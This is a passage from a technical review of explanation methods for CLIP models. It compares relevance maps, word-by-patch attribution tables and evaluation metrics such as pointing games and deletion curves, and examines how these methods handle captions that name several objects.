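The choice makes little difference for judging first-order methods. Most of the decline from one name to four comes from how the score is calculated, and would occur even if the map picked out all the named objects perfectly. Baniecki and colleagues call PGR a sanity check that interactions are needed, and the low scores do illustrate why one map cannot match four words to their own objects. But they do not measure how well GAME shows the regions that matter for the caption as a whole, which is what it was designed to do.

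### Should a word be negative on other objects?

PGR and the cross-attribution share are both based on the assumption that the relevance of "cat" should be negative on the apple. A person asked to mark the patches relevant to "cat" would more likely leave the apple unmarked.

Attributions of exactly zero don't affect PGR, because they add nothing to its numerator or denominator. But real attributions are seldom exactly zero, and small differences around zero can change the score. On the finer CLIP grid, a word has 49 patches on its own tile and 147 elsewhere. Suppose every patch on its own tile gets +0.3. PGR is 1.0 if every other patch gets −0.1 and 0.5 if every other patch gets +0.1, although the word's own tile stands out clearly in both cases.

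The zero point of an attribution depends on the method as well as the model. Moeller and colleagues measure attributions against a black image and a text made of padding tokens. Baniecki and colleagues set hidden patches to 0 after the usual colour adjustment, which makes them plain grey, and switch off hidden words inside the text encoder. A patch of green apple may raise the score compared with black but lower it compared with grey. This makes it risky to compare the signs from two methods, though comparing their peaks is safer.

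Moeller and colleagues reasonably interpret negative cross-attributions as evidence that CLIP models can actively penalise mismatches, but the cosine similarity can also produce negative signs by itself. In a hypothetical model, a cat and an apple each add a vector of length 1 to the image vector, at right angles to each other. The caption "a cat" has a similarity of 1 to a picture with only a cat. Adding an apple turns the image vector halfway towards the apple's direction, and the similarity falls to 0.71. A method that explains the cosine similarity would give the apple a negative attribution for "cat", although the apple has only reduced the cat's share of the image vector. The negative sign still shows that the two objects' vectors point in different directions in this model, because an apple with the same vector as the cat would not have lowered the score.

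The training data also give the model no general reason to treat an apple as evidence against a cat, since objects that often appear together will often share a caption. Moeller and colleagues frequently found positive cross-attributions in kitchens, bathrooms, streets and tennis courts. In a bathroom, a toilet is evidence for a sink, so an accurate map for the word "sink" would be positive on the toilet. Expecting negative values is easier to defend for the four-tile pictures, where a tractor and a goldfish have little to do with each other.

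If the relevance map for "sink" is positive on the toilet, the score drops whether the model relies on the toilet or the connection is an artefact of the attribution method. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* gives an example from image classification, with two different dogs in opposite corners of a grid. The classifier recognised each dog correctly in its own photograph, but in the grid, the second dog's features influenced the output for the first dog's class. A map that highlights both dogs may therefore be accurate, but the grid pointing game gives it a lower score.

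As a precaution, researchers usually build grids only from photographs that the model classifies confidently, and from different classes. Baniecki and colleagues use different classes in their four-tile test but don't filter the photographs by confidence, so some of the misplaced attribution may come from photographs that CLIP would misclassify even if they were shown alone.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) supplements the grid pointing game with stricter tests that disconnect some inputs from the output, so any attribution those inputs receive must be the method's mistake. For a dual encoder, a tester could encode the cat tile separately and apply the method to only that tile's similarity to the caption. The other three tiles would be displayed but not used to calculate the similarity.

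### Insertion and deletion curves

Insertion and deletion curves check how faithfully an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, and they need no boxes or tiles. In the deletion test, the tester removes patches from the picture, most important first, and records the similarity score after each step. If the explanation is right about what mattered, the score drops quickly. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and adds the most important patches first, so the score should rise quickly. Moeller and colleagues keep the caption fixed when they remove or insert patches, and the picture fixed when they remove or insert words.

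Baniecki and colleagues remove patches and words together. For each number $m$ of remaining inputs, they look for the set $M^{\max}_m$ that the explanation predicts will score highest and the set $M^{\min}_m$ that it predicts will score lowest. They then run the model on both and add up the differences:

$$\mathrm{AID}=\sum_{m}\Big(s(M^{\max}_m)-s(M^{\min}_m)\Big)$$

where $s$ is the model's similarity for the inputs that remain. The abbreviation stands for the area between the insertion and deletion curves, and a random explanation scores 0. For a first-order method, finding the two sets only takes sorting the inputs by their attributions. With interactions, the value of a patch depends on which words are still there, and there are far too many combinations to try, so Baniecki and colleagues build the sets up greedily, one input at a time.

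For a related measure, they hide inputs at random 1,000 times instead of singling out the extreme sets. They then compute the rank correlation between the similarities predicted from the explanation and those the model returns.

None of these measures takes location into account. In the picture of the doll between two parking meters, a map that links "doll" to the printed word "dollar" should do well on deletion if CLIP used the printed word, but it fails the pointing game because it highlights the word instead of the doll. The two kinds of test can therefore rank methods differently without either being wrong. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026), which proposes a better way to estimate such interactions, judges its explanations of CLIP by AID on 200 COCO pairs. A better AID score means that the explanation more accurately predicts the model's output on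 masked inputs, but the explanation could still match words to objects poorly if the model does.

A photograph with half its patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handles the intact picture. Moeller and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in the tests and added the hard negative captions because of it.

Deleting patches under a fixed caption can also miss a swap between two objects. In the running example, the tiles' totals over the three words are 7 for the cat, 4 for the apple, 3 for the butterfly and −4 for the tractor. Exchanging the rows of "apple" and "butterfly" leaves these totals unchanged, so removing tiles in order of their totals produces the same curve for the correct map and the swapped one. Removing words and patches together can reveal the difference. The swapped map predicts a high score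 for the word "apple" when only the butterfly tile is showing, but a model that distinguishes the two objects will return a low score.

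## What a single relevance map shows for a joint caption

A first-order map shows roughly the tile totals from the last example, without the separate rows for each word. Grad-ECLIP, by Zhao and colleagues, is a detailed example of how to compute such a map.

### How Grad-ECLIP builds its map

Each layer of CLIP's image encoder adds something to the class token, so the final class token is a running total. Zhao and colleagues write the image vector as a sum of the layers' contributions:

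$$f(I)\approx P(x_{\text{start}})+\sum_{t}P(o^{(t)})$$

Here $o^{(t)}$ is what the attention step of layer $t$ adds to the class token, $x_{\text{start}}$ is the class token before the first layer, and $P$ is the final projection. The formula is approximate because it treats $P$ as linear and leaves out the feed-forward step that follows attention in each layer.

In principle, the method makes a map for every layer and adds the maps together. The standard image map uses only the last layer, because that worked best for images. When Zhao and colleagues removed and inserted pixels in a COCO image-search test, the last layer's map scored 0.033 (higher is better), the last two layers together scored 0.027, and the last four scored −0.044.

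In that layer, the class token has a query vector $q$, and each patch $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The better a patch's key matches the query, the more of its value the class token takes in:

$$o=\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{C}}\right)v_i$$

where $C$ is the number of entries, or channels, in each vector. Grad-ECLIP then gives each channel a weight for the caption at hand. This is the gradient of the similarity score, $w_c=\partial s/\partial o_c$, which measures how much the score would rise if channel $c$ of the attention output rose slightly.

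Each position needs a weight too. The softmax weights would be the obvious choice, but in CLIP they fall almost entirely on a few patches. Zhao and colleagues "loosen" them by taking the raw matches $q\cdot k_i$ and rescaling them so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest 1. With $\lambda_i$ for the rescaled match, the relevance of patch $i$ is

$$H_i=\max\Big(0,\;\lambda_i\sum_c w_c\,v_{i,c}\Big)$$

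Suppose there are only two channels and a butterfly patch has the value (2, 1) and a position weight of 0.5. If the caption "a butterfly" gives channel weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the patch gets 0.5 × (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.4. If "a tractor" gives −0.3 and 0.4, the patch gets 0.5 × (−0.6 + 0.4) = −0.1, which the method sets to zero.

The maps look tidy partly because Zhao and colleagues use a slightly simplified CLIP, running the attention layer with a single head. CLIP normally splits the channels into several heads that each attend separately, and with that setting the maps also highlight some of the surroundings.

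For 12,419 ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, each map explained a single class name. The map's strongest point fell on the named object 89.0% of the time, or 83.6% without the position weights.

GAME, short for Generic Attention-Model Explainability, is an older method that Hila Chefer, Shir Gur and Lior Wolf published in 2021. It also covers models in which words attend directly to patches, which never happens in CLIP. GAME multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight, keeps the positive products and averages them over the heads. It updates a table of relevance at each layer, and the class token's row in the final table becomes the map. On the outlined ImageNet pictures, the strongest point in GAME's map fell on the object 47.1% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute its weaker results to CLIP's sparse attention.

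### The map for a cat, an apple and a butterfly

In the Grad-ECLIP formula, the values $v_i$ and the position weights $\lambda_i$ depend only on the picture. The caption affects the map only through a single set of channel weights $w$, which applies to the whole picture. The method therefore combines "cat", "apple" and "butterfly" into one set of weights before it scores any patch. If the model matches all three, the map highlights all their regions but doesn't show which word caused which region to be highlighted.

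In one of Zhao and colleagues' single-word maps, Grad-ECLIP highlighted a person's legs for the word "standing". It also highlighted some sticks in the background, probably because they were standing in the snow. If a longer caption included both "standing" and "sticks", a user would naturally attribute the highlight on the sticks to the word "sticks", even though "standing" could also have produced it.

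Grad-ECLIP can also apply the same steps to the text encoder to score each word. For "A dog is playing with frisbee", the words "dog" and "frisbee" stand out, as do the dog and the frisbee in the picture. However, the reader has to match each word to its region. Zhao and colleagues list linking the important words to the important regions as future work.

A second-order explanation is easy to convert into a first-order map, but the conversion cannot be reversed. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for their method, adding a fixed fraction of a patch's interactions to the patch's own attribution gives a valid first-order map.

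A dark region is also ambiguous. If the apple tile has +4 for "apple" but −2 for "cat" and −2 for "butterfly", the total is zero and the tile is dark in the joint map, even though it matched "apple" well. Longer lists contain more names that can lower the total for any one object.

A user could instead make three maps, one each for "a cat", "an apple" and "a butterfly". This is fast, because Grad-ECLIP takes about 0.017 seconds per map on a consumer graphics card. But these maps account for the joint score only if they add up to the map of the full caption.

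### Do the maps of single words add up?

Zhao and colleagues tested this on two-word phrases, using 60 random COCO photographs. For each photograph they chose a base word, a word that fitted the picture and a word that did not. With "horse" as the base word, for example, "young" fitted and "white" did not. They used adjectives with nouns for half the photographs and verbs with nouns for the other half. They compared the map for the whole phrase with three combinations of the maps for its two words. The table gives the average cosine similarity, where 1 means the two maps have the same shape.

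| How the word maps were combined | Adjective + noun, fitting | Verb + noun, fitting | Adjective + noun, not fitting | Verb + noun, not fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added | 0.975 | 0.981 | 0.948 | 0.976 |
| Larger value at each point | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.971 |
| Multiplied | 0.787 | 0.723 | 0.581 | 0.540 |

Multiplication, which highlights a region only if it is both "young" and "horse", fits worst. In the "young horse" picture, the other horses stayed highlighted and the young one became brighter. For "white horse", the map still highlighted the horses, although none of them was white.

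Zhao and colleagues conclude that CLIP separates a phrase into words and attends to each. The scores partly support this. A word's own score explained 61% of the variation in the phrase's score when the word fit, but only 11% when it did not.

The high similarities are weaker evidence than they look. Maps without negative values tend to score high on this measure. For example, a completely even map has a similarity of 0.85 to one whose four tiles hold 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 of the total. Taking the larger value at each point scored only 0.004 to 0.016 lower than adding, although the differences were statistically significant. The table also omits the simplest alternative, the noun's map alone. For phrases that did not fit, Zhao and colleagues report that the phrase's map had a similarity near 1 to the base word's map, so ignoring the extra word may predict the map about as well as adding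 it.

Some of the additivity also follows from the method itself. Write $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ for the image and text vectors scaled to length 1. The gradient of the score with respect to the image vector is then

$$\frac{\hat g-(\hat g\cdot\hat f)\,\hat f}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}$$

This expression is linear in $\hat g$, and the remaining steps up to the channel weights depend only on the image. If the text vector for "young horse" were an exact weighted sum of the vectors for "young" and "horse", the phrase's map would therefore be the same weighted sum of the two word maps for any image, apart from the clipping at zero. So the experiment is better evidence about how the text encoder combines two words than about how CLIP processes the image.

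It also did not include lists of nouns. The words in a phrase like "young horse" can describe the same region, while listed nouns such as "cat" and "apple" should highlight separate ones. When two maps do not overlap, adding them gives the same result as taking the larger value at each point, and multiplying them gives a blank map. A test on lists would therefore have to measure something else, such as how much weight each noun's map has in the joint map.

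There appears to be no published test of whether the maps for single nouns add up to the map for the joint caption. Baniecki and colleagues ran GAME and Grad-ECLIP on lists of one to four nouns, but PGR does not measure this. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) introduces ten new image sets with captions that grow in the same way, including one with fish, koala, balloon and laptop. Its images would suit such a test if someone also made a map for each noun alone.

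Even a perfect result would leave the matching open, because swapping the maps of two words does not change their sum.

### Does the map favour the dominant object?

Chen and colleagues concluded from their 80-class test on COCO that CLIP favours the most prominent object, and they argue that it treats the rest as context. If they are right, the relevance map for the joint caption should show mainly the cat.

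One paper reports that CLIP recognises about one object per COCO photograph on average, while the photographs average 2.9 labels each. But the paper's formulation uses a softmax, whose scores sum to one across classes. With a cut-off of one half, for instance, at most one class could count as recognised, however well the model had encoded the others.

Their relevance maps are more direct evidence. In pictures dominated by a plane, a motorcycle or a bus, the map for "person" left out the dominant object and highlighted odd places. The map for "motorcycle" included the rider, and in a picture of two animals, the map for "cat" also highlighted the dog. These are selected examples, each made with a single class name, so they show how a prominent object can disturb the map for another word, but not how three names share one map.

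Prominence is also different from size. In a test by Chen and colleagues, the ten classes that CLIP recognised most reliably included baseball bats as well as buses and elephants, and the ten hardest included refrigerators as well as toothbrushes and spoons. Their explanation is that the hard classes are things that are inconspicuous or usually appear with something else.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) report a larger set of measurements in *gScoreCAM*. They made maps for single class names and measured how much each map overlapped with the named object. They used 4,814 photographs with only one instance of each class, and grouped them by the number of classes present. All four methods they compared, including GAME, had lower overlap in photographs with seven to nine classes than in those with one to three. This fits the dominance claim, but objects in crowded photographs are probably smaller,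 and small objects are harder to outline with a coarse map even when the model has found them.

The same paper has an example that counts against the claim. When a green apple has a paper label reading "iPod" stuck on it, CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 99.7% and "Granny Smith" 0.1%. Yet the separate relevance map for "iPod" highlights the label, and the one for "Granny Smith" highlights the apple. CLIP still detected the apple, but it chose "iPod" because the classification task allowed only one answer.

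Other examples are mixed. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) found that CLIP's map for "a green circle" correctly highlighted the circle in a picture of geometric shapes. In Zhao and colleagues' dog-and-frisbee picture, the map for the full sentence put more weight on the frisbee than on the dog. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023), using maps from a method by Chefer and colleagues, reports that the original CLIP mostly highlights a single instance of an object that appears several times. It also reports a picture in which CLIP highlights every type of object, although the caption concerns only some of them.

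The attribution method itself can create an imbalance. In Grad-ECLIP, the position weights are the same for every caption. If the class token's query barely matches the butterfly's patches, those patches stay faint even under the caption "a butterfly". Plotting software can then exaggerate the difference, because it often scales a map to its own maximum. With the running example's totals of 7 for the cat and 3 for the butterfly, the butterfly would appear at 43% of the cat's brightness.

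The evidence so far supports the claim that prominent objects often distort CLIP's maps for other objects named on their own, which is weaker than the usual claim. No one has yet measured whether the map for a joint caption favours the most prominent named object, or by how much. If a caption names a cat and an apple, a map that highlights only the cat is not enough to conclude that CLIP ignored the apple.

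### What a single map is still good for

We can use a single map to answer questions that don't depend on which word produced which part of the relevance, such as whether the score came from the three objects or from the tablecloth. A fair measure would be the share of the map's relevance that falls on any of the named objects, since this doesn't require the map to separate them.

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) uses single maps in a similar way. Its method groups similar patches into clusters, blocks the image encoder's attention to each cluster in turn, and records how far the similarity drops. Because it hides whole clusters, it produces fewer scattered specks than gradient methods. In a deletion test on ImageNet, it scored 0.181 against 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP, where lower is better.

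The study compared the maps for CLIP's wrong answers with outlines of the main object. Only 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet came from reliance on the background, while 46.6% came from confusing similar-looking classes, such as mistaking a chimpanzee for a siamang (a kind of gibbon). Accuracy alone would not have distinguished these two kinds of error. With a joint caption, however, a cluster that contained both the cat and the apple would give them the same relevance, so the choice of clusters would need checking.

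Single maps can also help people predict which of two captions CLIP will prefer for the same picture. Zhao and colleagues showed 34 people ten photographs with two captions each and asked which caption would score higher. Participants saw only the picture and captions for the first five photographs, then also saw a Grad-ECLIP map for each caption for the other five. Accuracy rose from 67.6% to 80.0%.

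With five questions in each half, that is a gain of about 0.6 questions per person. The reported p-value of 0.032 corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.066. Zhao and colleagues varied which photographs appeared in which half, but the half with maps always came second, so practice may account for some of the improvement. They could have measured the effect of practice with a second group that answered all ten questions without maps.

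## Matching words to regions by similarity and by gradients

The quickest way to get a separate map for each word in a joint caption is to compare the word's vector with the vector of each image patch. CLIP's encoders output a vector for every patch and every token, although the image-caption score uses only the vectors of the class token and the end marker. If the vector for "apple" is closest to those of the patches that show the apple, the model seems to have matched the word to the object.

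### Comparing word vectors with patch vectors

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, introduced this kind of map as the image-text similarity map (ITSM). They put each patch's final output through the projection that CLIP normally applies only to the class token, then take its cosine similarity with the text vector. Their text was a short prompt that named one object. Later versions use the text encoder's output at a single token, which gives one map per word:

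$$S_{w,p}=\frac{t_w\cdot v_p}{\lVert t_w\rVert\,\lVert v_p\rVert}$$

Here $t_w$ is the projected output at word $w$, and $v_p$ is the projected output at patch $p$. A single matrix multiplication produces the values for all the words and patches, without gradients.

The original maps gave higher values, on average, to the rest of the image than to the named object. Li and colleagues took the average map value on the object and subtracted the average elsewhere, on a scale from −100 to 100. The result averaged −23.5 over three datasets for ViT-B/32, and it was negative for all five CLIP models they tried. Inverting the ViT-B/32 maps raised their average overlap with the objects from 18.5% to 38.0%, compared with 32.7% for GAME.

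CLIP's training doesn't prevent this. The score doesn't use the final patch outputs, so training never pushes the apple's patches towards the word "apple". But that can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues also trained new projection layers on top of the frozen encoders, pooling the patch outputs into the image vector so that they affected the score. The contrast between object and background was still slightly negative (−4.1) when they averaged the patches, but it rose to +16.7 when they took the largest value of each channel. An average is the same whichever patch holds the information, so training on it does little to keep the apple's information in the apple's patches.

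In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, the same group (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) later attributed the problem to attention, finding that patches in CLIP's last layer often attend to regions with a different meaning. They changed that layer so that each patch attends to patches with similar value vectors, which raised the contrast for ViT-B/16 on one dataset from −16.7 to +29.1. They also found that the map for a class name looks much like the map for an empty text, so they subtracted what the classes have in common. The resulting maps are much better at locating objects. But CLIP's score doesn't come from the modified attention, so a good map shows what information the network holds about the image, and not necessarily how it computed the caption's score of 0.30.

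A deletion test by Moeller and colleagues shows that the ordinary similarity map can fail to identify the patches that the score depends on. With OpenAI's CLIP on COCO pictures, the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) was 24.0 for the map made from final outputs and 20.5 for patches removed at random. The map did worse than removing patches at random, as one would expect if it favours the background.

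### What TCLIP adds

*What does CLIP see per token?* by Khan and Lee (2026) presents TCLIP, which applies the word-patch formula above and cleans up the resulting maps. It shifts the image by various distances in eight directions to make 25 versions, computes a map for each, realigns the maps, and averages them after dropping extreme values. It then fits two overlapping bell curves to the values, one for the object and one for the background, and sets values below the point where the curves cross to the map's minimum. A light blur removes the blocky edges.

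Khan and Lee describe the result as "decomposing the global CLIP score". It isn't a decomposition in the usual sense, because the entries don't add up to the score and no formula connects the two.

A less obvious problem is that later words can't affect earlier ones in CLIP's text encoder. The TCLIP map for "cat" in the joint caption is therefore identical to the map for the caption "a cat". One of Khan and Lee's examples is "a woman with her dog and cat". The vector for "with" contains nothing about a dog or a cat, so the caption "a woman with an umbrella" would give the same map for that word. Khan and Lee nevertheless present this map, which covers the area between the woman and her pets, as the model's grounding of a relation.

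By contrast, the output at the last name, "butterfly", can contain information about "cat" and "apple", so its map may also highlight those objects. Comparing the three maps therefore means comparing words that had different amounts of context.

Khan and Lee obtained their main results using single class names. On ImageNet pictures with outlined objects, the strongest point of the TCLIP map fell on the object 77.5% of the time, which they report as a new best. Their table for this test omits Grad-ECLIP, although their table for a segmentation test on the same pictures includes it. Zhao and colleagues had reported 89.0% for Grad-ECLIP on the same dataset. Grad-ECLIP also had a larger share of its map's energy on the object, at 0.600 against 0.445 for TCLIP.

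The two figures come from different models. TCLIP ran on ViT-B/32, while Zhao and colleagues used ViT-B/16 unless they said otherwise. The scores for the other methods in Khan and Lee's table match those of Zhao and colleagues with the fourth decimal cut off, so they apparently come from ViT-B/16 too. TCLIP therefore seems to have beaten the other methods in its table with a coarser grid of patches, which counts in its favour. Its 11.5-point deficit to Grad-ECLIP may also partly reflect the difference in models, and running Grad-ECLIP on ViT-B/32 would show whether it does. Still, the claim of a best result doesn't hold as stated. In the segmentation test, however, TCLIP scored higher than Grad-ECLIP on two of three measures, including overlap with the object (0.382 against 0.287).

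TCLIP's 77.5% is also surprisingly high. Li and colleagues found reversed maps on the same size of model in 2022, and Moeller and colleagues got only 21.4% on COCO with final patch and token outputs on ViT-B/16. ImageNet pictures are easier, since they usually show one large object, and a map can peak on the object even if its values are higher on average elsewhere. Thresholding can't explain the score, because it doesn't change the strongest patches. Averaging over shifted copies might explain it if the bright spots in the background are erratic and cancel out. Khan and Lee don't report a score without the shifts, so it is hard to say how much CLIP's vectors contribute and how much the averaging does.

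### From four scores to a word-by-patch table

Moeller and colleagues start from the score instead of the final patch outputs. In their notation, which differs from the one used earlier, $f$ is the score itself, $g(a)$ is the vector of image $a$, and $h(b)$ is the vector of caption $b$, so that $f(a,b)=g(a)\cdot h(b)$. They also need a reference for each input, meaning something that carries as little information as possible. The reference image $r$ is completely black and the reference text $r'$ consists of padding tokens. The quantity they explain is a contrast between four scores:

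$$\Delta=f(a,b)-f(r,b)-f(a,r')+f(r,r')$$

Suppose the photograph and the joint caption score 0.25. The caption scores 0.12 with the black image, the photograph scores 0.11 with the padding, and the two references score 0.10 with each other. Then

$$\Delta=0.25-0.12-0.11+0.10=0.12$$

The model gives an empty pair a score of 0.10. The caption alone adds 0.02 and the photograph alone adds 0.01, bringing the total to 0.13 of the full pair's 0.25. The other 0.12 appears only when the photograph and the caption are present together, and a table of words and patches should account for this part.

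Adding the same constant, such as 0.1, to every score also leaves the contrast unchanged, because the four additions cancel. Such a constant doesn't change CLIP's training penalty either.

The next step is to split $\Delta$ among the inputs. A difference between two values of a function equals the integral of its slope along the way from one to the other. Applying this once to the image and once to the text gives a double integral:

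$$\Delta=\int_{r'}^{b}\int_{r}^{a}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial^2 f(x,y)}{\partial x_i\,\partial y_j}\,dx_i\,dy_j$$

The index $i$ runs over the numbers that represent the image and $j$ over those that represent the text. For most functions this would take a lot of computation. In a dual encoder, though, each encoder's vector depends only on its own input, so the mixed slope is a sum of products, $\sum_k \frac{\partial g_k}{\partial x_i}\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial y_j}$, where $k$ runs over the entries of the two vectors. The double integral therefore separates into one integral for each encoder.

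Moeller and colleagues evaluate each integral along a straight line from the reference to the input. For the image this gives

$$J^{a}_{ki}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial g_k\big(r+\alpha(a-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A table of slopes like $\partial g_k/\partial x_i$ is called a Jacobian, so they call $J^a$ an integrated Jacobian. It records how strongly each input number affects each entry of the image vector, averaged over the way from the black image to the photograph. In practice they average over 50 steps. The text encoder has its own integrated Jacobian $J^b$, and the attribution for a pair of input numbers is

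$$A_{ij}=(a-r)_i\Big(\sum_k J^{a}_{ki}\,J^{b}_{kj}\Big)(b-r')_j$$

Each patch and each token has several hundred input numbers. Summing the $A_{ij}$ for one patch and one word gives a single entry $A_{w,p}$, and these entries add up to $\Delta$, apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps.

There is an easier way to picture the same calculation. The four-term contrast can be factored:

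$$\Delta=\big(g(a)-g(r)\big)\cdot\big(h(b)-h(r')\big)$$

The integrated Jacobians divide the first bracket (the change in the image vector) among the patches and the second (the change in the text vector) among the words. $A_{w,p}$ is the product of the shares for word $w$ and patch $p$.

For instance, take vectors with only two entries and a picture with one cat patch and one apple patch. Let the cat patch contribute (0.3, −0.1) to the image vector and the apple patch (−0.1, 0.3). Let the word "cat" contribute (0.3, 0) to the text vector and "apple" (0, 0.3). The table is then

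| Word | Cat patch | Apple patch |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" | +0.09 | −0.03 |
| "apple" | −0.03 | +0.09 |

The entries add up to 0.12, the same as the contrast above.

ITSM and the gradient method can both be seen as multiplying a patch vector by a word vector. ITSM uses the encoder's output at each position, while Moeller and colleagues use each position's contribution to the image and text vectors that CLIP compares. The contribution of "cat" also depends on the rest of the caption, because CLIP takes the text vector at the end marker, after the model has read "apple" and "butterfly". The map for "cat" can therefore change when the user adds more objects to the list.

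### How well it finds the named objects

The table below shows results for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16. The first and last columns give the share of words whose strongest patch fell inside the object's box, and the middle one gives the median pointing game energy.

| Method | COCO, strongest patch | COCO, median energy | Flickr30k, strongest patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITSM on final outputs | 21.4% | 18.1% | 23.3% |
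| ITSM on a hidden layer | 38.1% | 29.8% | 37.4% |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9% | 27.9% | 33.1% |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6% | 38.6% | 51.4% |
| Moeller and colleagues | 79.0% | 72.3% | 72.1% |

The second row is the fairest test of plain similarity, because it uses the same hidden layer as the gradient method. It does better than the final outputs but gets only about half as many hits as the gradient method. InteractionLIME fits a simple model to the scores of partly masked inputs. Its code isn't public, so Moeller and colleagues wrote their own version, which they found very sensitive to its settings. Someone who knew the method better might get better results.

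Interaction-CAM is a special case of the paper's own method, with one step instead of 50 and both references set to zero. Because both settings change at once, we can't tell from the 24-point gap on COCO whether the extra steps or the better references matter more, though it would be easy to test each change separately.

The gradient method also did well when tested on the score instead of on boxes. Its area was 16.3 in the deletion test where ITSM did worse than chance, compared with 20.5 for random removal. Its advantage was less clear for ranking words, where InteractionLIME did slightly better on a model fine-tuned on COCO and about as well on OpenAI's model.

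The scores can be used to compare models if the attribution method is held fixed. OpenAI's coarser ViT-B/32 reached 69.1% on COCO, about ten points below ViT-B/16. Five models that other groups trained on different web collections scored between 52.3% and 63.3%, and the one trained on LAION scored highest of the five.

These weaker models improved a lot after a little extra training. Moeller and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION model for five rounds on COCO's training captions, with the ordinary contrastive loss and no boxes. Its accuracy rose from 63.3% to 83.2% and its median energy from 49.4% to 71.1%. OpenAI's model, which started higher, rose from 79.0% to 82.9%. On Flickr30k, the LAION model rose from 52.0% to 61.8% after fine-tuning on Flickr30k's training captions.

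In one picture, the untuned LAION model gave the word "surfboard" a negative attribution on the surfboard itself. After tuning, the board stood out clearly. The results improved most for horses, benches, giraffes, airplanes and clocks.

The model improved even though the extra training used only whole captions and whole pictures, with no information about where objects were. This agrees with the control experiment by Kargi and colleagues, in which ordinary fine-tuning on COCO removed much of CLIP's trouble with wrongly added objects. Whole-caption training seems able to teach a model to connect words with regions if the captions are of the right kind. However, the tests used pictures from the same collection as the tuning, so they don't show that the better connections carry over to other photographs.

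### Two objects and their cross-attributions

The results most relevant to a joint query come from the COCO pictures with two different objects that each appear once. The attribution between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases. The attribution between a word and the other object was negative in 65.6% of cases, and in 70.1% after fine-tuning on COCO.

The first number is less impressive than it looks, because a map that was positive everywhere would score 100%. It is also well above the 79.0% of words whose strongest patch was in the right box. The samples and possibly the models differ, but the gap is probably due to many misses in which the right object got positive attribution but something else got more.

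The second number means that the other object raised the score for the word in about a third of cases. In a picture of a cat and an apple, this would mean that the apple's patches count as evidence for "cat". Fine-tuning helped a lot with finding objects but reduced this effect only slightly.

For each of three models, Moeller and colleagues hand-sorted about 200 of the worst misses, in which less than a fifth of the positive attribution fell inside the box. In all three models, about half of these misses came from scenes whose objects usually occur together. The rest were attributions that spilled just over the edge of the box, plus a small share of cases involving partly covered objects, strange scenes, or real misidentifications.

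To learn the difference between a sink and a toilet from whole captions, a model would need images of bathrooms with only one of them, and captions that say which. Moeller and colleagues suggest adding such examples, synthetic ones if necessary. The two-object figures may understate how well a model does with a cat, an apple and a butterfly, which don't usually appear together.

### Captions that name an absent object

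If the caption says "a cat, an apple and a butterfly" and there is no butterfly, a good method should show that "butterfly" matches nothing in the image. Similarity maps are badly suited to this. ITSM rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so even an absent object gets a bright spot somewhere. TCLIP's threshold divides the patches into object and background whether or not the object is present. The gradient method keeps its original scale, so the row for an absent object can be weak or negative throughout.

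Moeller and colleagues tested this with their hard negative captions, in which a plausible wrong object replaces a correct one. In the hand-made set of COCO pairs, the score fell in 95.2% of cases. The attribution between the replaced word and the original object's box also fell in 95.2%, though not necessarily in the same pairs. They describe this small set as 100 pairs, but 95.2% isn't a possible share of exactly 100, so they must have evaluated a slightly different number.

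They also ran the test on HNC, a larger collection with captions generated from templates. CLIP's score fell in 89.1% of pairs there, but the attribution at the object's box fell in only 74.1%. So in at least 15% of pairs, the score fell and the attribution at the box did not. The method must have attributed the drop to something else, perhaps other words or the background. In those cases, a user who looked only at the box would not learn why the score fell.

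These percentages are much higher than the 40.2% that Kargi and colleagues found for CLIP with wrong objects, because the tests change the caption in different ways. Changing "butterfly" to "dragonfly" introduces a mistake and also removes a correct word, whereas Kargi and colleagues added a wrong object and left the correct caption intact. An added wrong object is harder for CLIP to detect, and it is closer to what happens when a user adds one object too many to a search.

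Detecting a fall in attribution also requires a correct caption for comparison, which a user doesn't normally have. Nam, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP*, look for the wrong word in a single caption. Their method, CLIP4DM, computes GAME's products of attention weights and gradients in the last three layers of the text encoder, but keeps the negative values. It also averages the layers instead of multiplying them, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. The row for the end marker gives one number per token, and any word whose tokens average below a small negative threshold counts as wrong.

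On FOIL, a set of COCO captions with one noun replaced by a similar one, the word with the lowest attribution was the wrong one in 73.2% of cases with ViT-B/32 and 83.6% with the much larger ViT-H/14. On a similar test with a wider range of objects, the figures were 60.3% and 71.6%. ALOHa, a slower method that combines an object detector with language models and also needs reference captions, scored 40.0% on FOIL and 45.2% on the second test. Keeping the positive products as well as the negative ones helped slightly. Leaving out the attention weights lowered ViT-H/14's score on the second test from 71.6% to 42.3%.

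This is good evidence that CLIP's text encoder reacts to particular wrong words. But in these tests, the caption is already known to contain a wrong word, and the method only has to identify it. When Nam and colleagues tested whether a caption contained a mistake at all, adding attributions to the plain CLIP score clearly helped only the larger model. With ViT-B/32, average precision barely changed, going from 0.707 to 0.714 on FOIL and from 0.692 to 0.690 on the wider test.

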